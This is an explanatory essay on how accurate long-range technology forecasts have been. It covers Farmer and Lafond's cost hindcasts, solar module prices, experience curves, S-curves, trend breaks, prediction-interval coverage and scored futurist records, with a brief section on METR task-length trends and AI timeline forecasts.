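Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting costs for years that had already passed, using only earlier data. They started with 66 products, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, including chemicals, memory chips and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by more than chance could easily explain. For each product they took six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward one year at a time and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

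The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted at both short and long horizons. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to continue into the next. A parameter of 0.63 fitted the data best, which means that an unexpected 10 per cent rise in cost leads to a further rise of about 6 per cent the following year.

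This number is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they instead estimated the parameter for each product separately and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. The higher figure may therefore compensate for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. Still, a single number gave a good match at nearly all of the 20 horizons, which would be surprising if the model were badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond say the records are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified.

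The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The evidence is thin, but an optimistic bias would matter for forecasts several decades ahead.

The hindcasts may also make forecasting look easier than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 products they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Experts had expected otherwise, and Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The hindcasts are a good test of how far an improving technology strays from its trend, but not of whether a new technology will improve at all.

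The long-range results also depend on only a few products. Milk production in the United States has by far the longest record, at 79 years. The record lengths imply that milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Only nine products have records long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every product equal weight did not change the overall picture. They also extended the test to 73 years and got similar results, but every forecast beyond 34 years is for milk.

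### Solar panels at 5, 20 and 50 years

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which are a good test because their price has fallen so far. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The 33 yearly changes they used gave a drift of −0.10 (a fall of just under 10 per cent a year) and a volatility, *K*, of 0.15.

For a forecast 20 years ahead, *T* + *T*²/*m* is 20 + 400/33, or about 32.1. Its square root is 5.67, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.85. Multiplying that by about 2.04, the value from Student's *t* distribution for a 95 per cent margin of error, gives 1.73. Because this is a difference in the logarithm of the price, the price itself could be higher or lower than the forecast by a factor of about 5.7.

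The table repeats this for other horizons, and then again with the autocorrelation of 0.63.

| Horizon | Share of variance from the misjudged rate | 95% margin without autocorrelation | 95% margin with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 2.1 times either way | 2.6 times either way |
| 20 years | 38% | 5.7 times either way | 10.5 times either way |
| 50 years | 60% | 31 times either way | 108 times either way |

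The central forecast for 2063, fifty years after 2013, is about half a cent per watt. With autocorrelation, the margin of error runs from 0.005 cents to 60 cents, which makes the forecast close to useless for anyone deciding whether to build a power station. Fifty years is also well beyond the 20 years of the main test, so the 50-year figures are only what the formula implies if the process doesn't change for half a century.

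A forecast with a wide margin of error can still be useful. Transistors, with a *K* of 0.24, are more volatile than solar modules, and Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the less predictable it tends to be. By the same calculation, with autocorrelation, the cost of a transistor 20 years ahead is uncertain by a factor of almost 40 either way. But the central forecast is a 22,000-fold reduction, so even the pessimistic end of the range is a fall of more than 500-fold. For solar modules, by contrast, the 20-year range includes a price higher than today's.

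This helps explain how writers with little data could be right that computing would get much cheaper. The trend was so fast that they could be wrong by a factor of 40 about its size and still get the direction right. Social trends such as productivity or working from home move much more slowly, so a far smaller error can make a forecast wrong about the direction.

### How the 2013 forecast turned out

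For 2025, twelve years ahead, the same method gives a central forecast of $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars. Overall US prices rose by a little over a third in those years, so this is about $0.34 in 2025 dollars. The 95 per cent margin of error, allowing for autocorrelation, runs from about $0.06 to $1.80.

Prices fell faster than the central forecast. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), lists 2025 European prices of $0.15 per watt for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. In early 2026 the cheapest category cost $0.07. All these prices are within the margin of error, and the price of high-efficiency modules is only about one standard deviation below the central forecast.

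A forecast of solar module prices can also look far too high in one country and nearly perfect in another. Fazal (2026), in *Solar Panel Prices 2026*, put Chinese modules at $0.11 per watt in September 2026. Casey (2026) reported in *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza* that the median price of a module assembled in the United States was $0.30 per watt in July 2026. Long historical series have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, including Farmer and Lafond's own figures for 2004 to 2009, and uses European prices from 2010 onwards.

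It is also unclear whether the technology improved as fast as prices fell. Dardour and colleagues explain that Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling modules at close to or below the cost of making them. Prices cannot stay below cost for ever. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes them as fairly stable by early 2026, after a dramatic drop since 2022. If manufacturers close factories and prices recover, part of the drop will have been temporary, as the fixed-line model would predict.

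One success is weak evidence for a margin of error this wide. The top of the range for 2025 is 28 times the bottom, so the outcome was likely to fall inside it. A better test is whether about 95 per cent of outcomes across many technologies fall inside such ranges, which is why Farmer and Lafond needed the other 52.

### When will two curves cross?

Many forecasts, including Toffler's forecast of the electronic cottage, depend on whether one trend will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond's method can estimate the probability that one will be ahead of the other at a given date.

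They imagined a rival to solar modules that costs a third as much and is not getting cheaper on average. With solar prices falling by about 10 per cent a year, the central forecast is that solar matches the rival's price after 11 years. But the chance that solar is cheaper at that point is only 50 per cent. If the rival's price is as volatile as solar's, the chance rises to only about 71 per cent after 20 years, nine years after the expected crossing.

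A more basic problem for Toffler is that one of his trends, the rising price of petrol, may not have been a trend. Farmer and Lafond note that coal, adjusted for inflation, costs about the same as it did in 1890, and that much the same is true of oil and gas. Their record for crude oil has no significant drift. The rise in oil prices during the 1970s was probably a run of large shocks, though it looked like a trend to someone writing in 1980. A random walk with no drift often produces such runs, and they give no reason to expect the next shock to go the same way.

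### Does it help to know how much people will make?

Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from the passage of time alone, but people presumably get better at making things by making them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent and the hundredth plane costs $1 million, the two-hundredth will cost $800,000 and the four-hundredth $640,000.

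*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law in hindcasts of 51 products, nearly all of them from the earlier study. The hindcasts gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

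Production also tends to grow exponentially, and when it grows steadily, the total made so far adds little to a cost forecast based on the year alone. The total number of transistors ever made grew by about 0.58 a year in logarithms, and their cost fell by about 0.85 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in that total. Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of 0.49 a year in logarithms, almost exactly the 0.50 estimated from time alone.

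Production grows faster in some years than in others, but these swings hardly show in the running total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for how much the total smooths them out. For a product whose output grows by about 10 per cent a year, the yearly growth of the total varies less than a quarter as much as the yearly growth of output.

For solar modules, they estimated that each doubling of production cut costs by 23 per cent. Assuming that production would keep growing at its past rate, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts, though Wright's law had a slightly narrower margin of error. They warn that their products came from published studies of experience curves, and so are probably not typical of technology in general. They also had to estimate the total output of each product before records began.

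The difference between the two laws matters most when someone tries to change the trend. If experience causes costs to fall, a government can make solar power cheaper by paying people to install it, but if costs fall with time regardless, the subsidy only increases the number of panels installed. A correlation between production and cost can't show whether experience causes the fall, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

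Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer tried to avoid this problem in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government bought weapons because of the war, not because they had become cheaper. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passing of time. Lafond's review *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) summarises a decade of this work and sets out what remains to be done.

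If experience matters even half as much as Wright's law implies, companies that rushed to buy computers in the 1950s helped make later ones cheaper. A forecaster who takes falling prices as given and then predicts how people will respond misses that their response is one of the reasons prices fall.

A forecast of cost may also need a forecast of production, which can be harder. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of electricity by 2050. Solar power actually supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation was far too high, although the agency's scenario looks too low. Farmer and Lafond predicted the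 price of solar modules well but greatly overestimated how many people would install, probably because growth of more than 30 per cent a year cannot last once a technology is a large part of its market.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits S-curves to production, so that growth slows as the technology matures. Its central forecast is that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (85 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today. But the 90 per cent margin of error runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a 16-fold range after 24 years.

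## Why do the margins of error themselves become less reliable?

A 90 per cent margin of error, even one as wide as that for solar power in 2050, is reliable if nine outcomes in ten fall inside such ranges. The 90 per cent figure is harder to believe at long horizons, because forecasters calculate it by assuming that a particular model is correct, and a longer forecast allows more time for that assumption to fail.

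### Uncertainty within a model and about it

The commuter who expects her drive to take between 40 and 55 minutes, nine days out of ten, bases that range on a log of past drives, which vary with the weather and the traffic. Her model is the assumption that the next drive will be much like those in the log, and the variation among them is uncertainty within that model. Uncertainty about the model is the chance that the assumption is wrong, perhaps because the council has closed a bridge or she has changed jobs. She can't estimate that chance from her log.

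For tomorrow's drive this hardly matters. If she uses the same log to predict a drive ten years from now, the range will still be 40 to 55 minutes, but it no longer deserves a 90 per cent probability. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she will still have the same commute, and that a different commute would fall inside the range one time in four. The real chance is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64, or 64 per cent

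The calculation is easy, but she has no good way to find the 60 per cent or the one in four. Farmer and Lafond's formula has the same limitation, because it assumes that the true rate of change stays constant, and even a long record can't show whether it will.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Few things can grow exponentially for ever, so forecasters often expect an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Suppose a product's sales start at 1 and follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 100. A forecaster who has seen only the first five years could match those sales to within 1 per cent by assuming exponential growth of 38.8 per cent a year. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 would fit about as well.

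| Year | S-curve, ceiling of 100 | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 23 | 26 | 27 |
| 15 | 61 | 122 | 137 |
| 20 | 89 | 418 | 705 |

By year 20 the exponential forecast is almost eight times too high, and she could not have foreseen this from its margin of error. Because the early growth was so steady, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95 per cent margin of only about 10 per cent either way, or roughly 640 to 770, whereas the outcome is 89.

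A careful forecaster with perfect data might notice that growth had slipped from 39.4 per cent in the first year to 37.9 per cent in the fifth, but with real data she would probably dismiss such a small change as noise. Measurement errors of 3 per cent would widen the margin to about 2.5 times either way, which is still far below 89.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to see how the uncertainty in the fitted ceiling depends on the amount of noise and the share of the curve that the data cover. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

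In the example above, sales don't reach half of their ceiling until almost year 14. The rule is also hard to apply while growth is under way, because a forecaster can't know that she has seen half of the curve unless she already knows the ceiling. And since the simulated data came from S-curves, the 90 per cent does not include the chance that real growth follows some other shape.

Even the confidence level attached to the rule is uncertain. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same 20 per cent error for the same conditions, but with 95 per cent confidence instead of 90, which halves the stated chance of a larger error.

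A margin of error calculated from only the early part of a curve can miss the true curve, even if the forecaster knows that growth follows an S-curve. In *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves* (2020), a blogger called Jeremy generated 100 points from an S-curve, added noise, and calculated 95 per cent margins from the early points alone. The margins began to contain the true curve only once he used about 30 per cent of the data, when the curve had started to rise clearly above the noise. He tested one curve with one kind of noise, so 30 per cent is not a general threshold. A real forecaster would also have the harder job of deciding whether to fit an S-curve at all.

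Modis estimated in 2007 that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to real data over 22 years, and he had seen later data contradict forecasts from excellent fits. He warned that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low because they let the curve flatten as early as the data allow. To compensate, he usually made several fits and kept the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. He replied to his critics that this was within the expected error. That is fair, because a single miss of that size can't discredit a margin of 20 per cent.

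In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, Modis writes that forecasters who use S-curves usually give no figures for the uncertainty of their curves, mostly because there is no theory from which to derive them. Readers therefore usually have no margin of error to check.

A forecaster can also fit a good S-curve to the wrong quantity. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits one to the cumulative production of crude oil by traditional methods in the United States. The data cover 85 per cent of the curve, so the 95 per cent margin of error for the ceiling is only 2.8 per cent either way. But the curve leaves out fracking, which releases oil from shale. A forecast of all American oil based on the traditional record would have shown a long decline, whereas total output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. The narrow margin may be sound for traditional oil, but it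 does not account for the possibility that a new method will start a new curve.

### When the process behind a trend changes

Fracking was a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind a trend. Modis allows for such cases by saying that an S-curve holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketing managers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. They always answered "many times", so he told them that the forecast already allowed for it. He accepted that an event with no precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, would be a good reason to doubt the forecast. Such an event becomes more likely as the forecast horizon lengthens.

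Computing had its own break in trend in the mid-2000s. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues had shown that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster and uses less power, so a chip with many more transistors runs no hotter. Chipmakers relied on this principle, known as Dennard scaling, for about thirty years. But a transistor that works at a very low voltage leaks current even when switched off. By about 2005 the leakage was so bad that chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and much faster chips would have overheated.

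This was hard to foresee from the trend in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's 486 ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, so clock speed grew by about 40 per cent a year. Someone who extended this rate for another 20 years would have predicted about 3,000 gigahertz in 2024. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6 gigahertz, so the forecast would have been roughly 500 times too high.

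The forecast would have been wrong even with a generous margin of error. If clock speeds had been as volatile as solar module prices, Farmer and Lafond's formula, with its allowance for autocorrelation, would have given a 95 per cent margin of about a factor of 20 in either direction. Engineers who studied leakage had a much better chance of foreseeing the problem than anyone who looked only at past speeds.

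The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after 2005, but chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead of making a single processor faster. Transistors later began to shrink more slowly. Intel said in 2015 that each new generation of chips was taking closer to two and a half years than two, and the generation it had planned for 2016 did not reach large-scale production until 2019. A forecast of "computing power" made in 2004 could therefore have been nearly right or 500 times too high, depending on which measure the forecaster chose.

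The possibility that a trend will break makes the probability attached to a margin of error uncertain. Suppose a trend has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. If a 95 per cent margin of error is sound as long as there is no break, the chance that the outcome falls inside it is at least 0.82 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent, whatever happens after a break. The chance rises to about 96 per cent if every outcome after a break also falls inside the margin.

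| Horizon | Chance of no break | Guaranteed coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 78% | 96% |
| 20 years | 67% | 63% | 97% |
| 30 years | 55% | 52% | 97% |
| 50 years | 36% | 35% | 98% |

The true coverage is probably well above the minimum, because many breaks are small, and one in year 29 would hardly affect a forecast for year 30. But the forecaster can't say how far above without estimating what happens after a break. She would need the same estimate to know how much to widen the margin, because a 30-year margin that contained every outcome without a break would still have to contain 89 per cent of the outcomes after one to reach 95 per cent coverage.

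She also doesn't know whether the yearly chance of a break is 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the guaranteed coverage after 30 years is 70 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is 20 per cent. The trend's history doesn't help much, because even with a 5 per cent yearly risk, about one trend in five would last 30 years without a break.

### How often do outcomes fall inside the margin?

Stated margins have a poor record even over a few months or years. In 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the results of the M-competition, which tested forecasting methods on 1,001 series of mostly economic and business data. They withheld the last part of each series and compared forecasts of it with what had happened. *Confidence Intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) tested margins of error on the same series. About the right share of observations fell outside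 the margins in the data used to fit the models, but far more did in the forecast period. This was true of most series, horizons and methods.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, compared margins of error with actual outcomes for forecasts made by exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent data. For 111 of the 1,001 series, he calculated 95 per cent margins in the usual way, by assuming that errors follow the bell curve, and only 79 per cent of outcomes fell within them. Across all 1,001 series, the figure was 78 per cent.

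| Series | Coverage of usual 95% margins | Coverage of Gardner's wider 95% margins |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 79% | 96% |
| Monthly | 80% | 96% |
| Quarterly | 72% | 96% |
| Annual | 63% | 83% |
| Fewer than 20 past observations | 57% | 83% |

If the errors did follow the bell curve, coverage of 79 per cent would mean that real errors were typically about one and a half times as large as the forecaster had calculated. For the annual series, they would have been more than twice as large. The annual results matter most for long-range technology forecasts, which often rely on a short run of yearly figures. But the 63 per cent is a rough figure, because there were only 20 annual series and half of them had no more than 13 observations to fit a model to.

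One reason for the gap is that forecasters choose a model because it fits the past. Some of that fit is luck that won't carry over to the future, so margins based on it are too narrow. The more models a forecaster tries before choosing one, the more luck she is likely to mistake for accuracy. Errors also include more extreme values than the bell curve allows. Gardner reports that Makridakis and Robert Winkler could not find a distribution that described the errors in the 1,001 series reasonably well.

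Breaks in trend also made the margins less reliable. Gardner describes one quarterly series whose trend changed direction just after the period he used to fit the model. Only three of the next eight observations fell inside the usual 95 per cent margins.

Gardner's solution was to use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It states that at most 1/*k*² of outcomes can be more than *k* standard deviations from the average. To leave no more than 5 per cent outside, *k* has to be about 4.5, compared with 1.96 for the bell curve, so the margins are more than twice as wide. They contained all eight observations in the series that changed direction and 96 per cent of outcomes overall, but still only 83 per cent in the annual series. Gardner admits that nothing guarantees the same success with other data. The inequality assumes that the forecaster knows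 the true standard deviation, and the extra width worked mainly because it happened to offset her underestimate of it.

Gardner's results also give some evidence that coverage falls as the horizon grows. Across the 1,001 series, the usual margins contained 86 per cent of outcomes one period ahead and 72 per cent six periods ahead. Beyond eight periods only the monthly series remained, and their coverage stayed between 74 and 79 per cent up to 18 months ahead, with no clear decline. The results are good evidence that such margins are too narrow in general, but no forecast in the competition went further than six years, so they can't show how much worse the problem becomes for forecasts 30 years ahead.

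Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports results for the 3,003 series of a later competition, the M3. Theta, a simple method that had done very well in that competition, produced 90 per cent margins that contained 82 to 85 per cent of outcomes, depending on the kind of series.

Margins of error can also be accurate on average but much too narrow or too wide in individual cases. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested several methods on data from nine simulated processes. Averaged over all nine, the 80 per cent margins of Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 contained between 80 and 83 per cent of outcomes. In individual tests the figure ranged from 58 to 92 per cent, and no method had reliable margins for all nine processes. Someone forecasting a single technology needs to know which of those tests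 her case resembles.

Forecasters can correct their margins as results come in, widening them after too many misses and narrowing them after too few. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes software for doing this, reports 90 per cent margins that contained close to 90 per cent of outcomes over a whole test, although the share rose and fell appreciably during it. This kind of correction requires many outcomes. A company that forecasts demand every day has hundreds within a year, but someone who makes a 30-year forecast waits 30 years for the first one. Farmer and Lafond avoided this wait by using hindcasts of many technologies, but their main test stopped at 20 years. Expert judgement is not an easy substitute for the formula, because experts tend to be overconfident about their own ranges.

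### Many trends do last

Many technology trends have lasted for decades, and people who predicted their end have often been mistaken. In the early 1980s, many engineers doubted that chipmakers could use light to print circuits with features much smaller than a micrometre. Chipmakers later printed features dozens of times smaller than that.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a more famous mistake of this kind. The essay *Generalizing from One Trend* recounts that in 1968 he predicted hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was right that the population would keep growing, and it grew by even more than he had thought would lead to disaster. He also expected food production to fall behind, but it kept up. The essay adds that even professionals find it very hard to tell when a trend will stop.

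A long record should therefore raise confidence that a trend will continue, and a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose someone knows only that a trend has lasted *n* years without a break, and at first considers every possible yearly risk of a break equally likely. The chance that the trend will last another *T* years is then (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *T* + 1). After 33 unbroken years, the chance of another 30 is 34 ÷ 64, or 53 per cent. After 60 unbroken years, it is 67 per cent. The rule may be too pessimistic about trends whose causes people understand well, because it starts by treating very high risks as being as likely as low ones. Even so, a break within 30 years would be unlikely only if the trend had a much longer record than most technologies have.

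There is also a selection effect, since people remember the trends that lasted. In 2004, clock speed would have been an excellent example of a trend that had proved the sceptics wrong.

If nobody can tell when a trend will end or what will replace it, continuing the trend may well be the best single forecast. But that uncertainty makes it hard to justify being 95 per cent sure that the outcome will fall within the forecast's margins of error.

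### Forecasts of AI from the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a person would need for the software tasks that a system can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend gave an 80 per cent margin of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for tasks that take a person a month. That margin left out possible changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work, which METR's researchers said accounted for most of their uncertainty. Progress has since been faster, but its shape remains unclear. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four kinds of curve fit the newer data equally well. The exponential curve reached 125-year tasks in mid-2032 on average, one faster curve reached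 them in late 2029, and an S-curve almost never did. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the choice of tasks often makes a system's result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used METR's trend, has revised its dates several times. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) criticised the group's own use of METR's trend, because it was unclear what length of task would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any would. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best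 human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They concluded that the model had been wrong and started looking for the reason.

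## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

The target dates of many long-range forecasts made from the 1960s to the 1990s have passed, so researchers can count how many came true. The share they report ranges from 3 to 89 per cent. Some forecasters were more skilful than others, but much of this range comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as correct.

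### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

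This rule can be stricter than a majority vote. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, most of the panel thinks it came true, but it fails because its average is about 2.4. The rule can also be more lenient. A forecast with four 1s and four 3s passes even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was.

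The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Two forecasts of human hibernation were among the four worst, along with mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while every other field scored below about 50 per cent. He thought this was because the trends towards cheaper and more capable computers were already visible in 1967 and then continued.

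Kay drew a similar lesson from the same list. Someone who extended the past pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. So the success in computing is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks, because aircraft and medicines had also been improving quickly, and a forecaster in 1967 had no sure way of knowing which trend would last.

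Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant this in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). He pointed to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought each of the main 100 more than 83 per cent likely. Untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a general knowledge question tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, much better than Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent. In their defence, Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

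### Military technology for 2020

The best-known favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources dated 1991 to 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts they felt qualified to assess, so each forecast had four to ten judges.

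The judges counted a forecast as correct if someone, anywhere in the world, had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. By other measures, 81 per cent of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89 per cent described a line of research that had advanced and still looked promising. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), which summarises the result for the NATO Defense College, puts accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

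The 89 per cent figure does not measure accuracy. It might still interest someone who manages a research budget, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argued that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. But research can progress for decades without producing anything people can use, as nuclear fusion research has.

Even the 76 per cent probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and some of those they kept were easy, such as the forecasts that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, would be available. Satellites had carried such sensors since 1972. The 81 also included a forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform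 would have one. Exactly one of these would be right unless such a gun appeared on some other ground or air platform but not on a gunship. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements about what might be possible into flat predictions, which were harder to get right, and they published two years before the deadline. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they considered a more serious limitation.

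The comparison between technologies is more convincing than the overall score, because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a statistically significant difference. Albright had found the same pattern with other forecasts and other judges. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though its data did not show why.

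This supports only the technical part of the information society forecasters' argument. Kott and Perconti's judges would rate a forecast of a battlefield network as accurate if the network worked, even if it did not affect the outcomes of wars.

### Famous futurists, scored harshly and kindly

Luu reached a much lower estimate by checking what futurists had written. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose record he already knew. Patrick Dixon, the author of *Futurewise* (1998), scored highest, at 10 per cent. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Naisbitt's predictions, and most of Toffler's, were too vague to score.

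Some of these errors came from extending a trend. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual increase had been about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil had overstated the trend he was extending.

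Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning a year or two off. Luu scored a list on Wikipedia that one of these admirers had cited. It may not contain the same predictions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Luu's figures can also be based on very few predictions. He read about half of Kaku's book and says Kaku's score would rise from 3 to 6 per cent if he gave full marks to a prediction that had received half. That implies he scored about 17 predictions and thought one of them half right.

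Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, judged the record of three science fiction writers to be "fine", though he admitted that he had no clear standard for the term. Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, often about things that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein got closer to 35 per cent right. Karnofsky and Luu assessed different people, so both could be right about the ones they chose.

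Futurists tend to rate their own forecasts more generously. Andy Hines reported on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues had been about 67 per cent accurate, then described rereading Albright's article as cold water in the face.

Famous forecasts make accuracy harder to judge, because people remember striking successes and forget the rest. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right still has 20 successes to advertise. In 2014 the press celebrated forecasts that Asimov had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no count of how many were right. Famous blunders are just as misleading, so Preece's remark about errand boys is a poor basis for judging Victorian engineers.

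### One forecast, several verdicts

A forecast made in 1964 was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information would be in use between 1971 and 1991. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Muehlhauser uses it as an example of vague wording. He asks whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Whether the forecast is judged correct depends on the answer, and on several other choices a judge has to make.

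| What the judge requires | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A working system, even an experimental one | Correct |
| Thousands of users by 1991 | Correct, since researchers and lawyers were searching online databases in the 1970s |
| Millions of users by 1991 | Correct, mainly because of French videotex |
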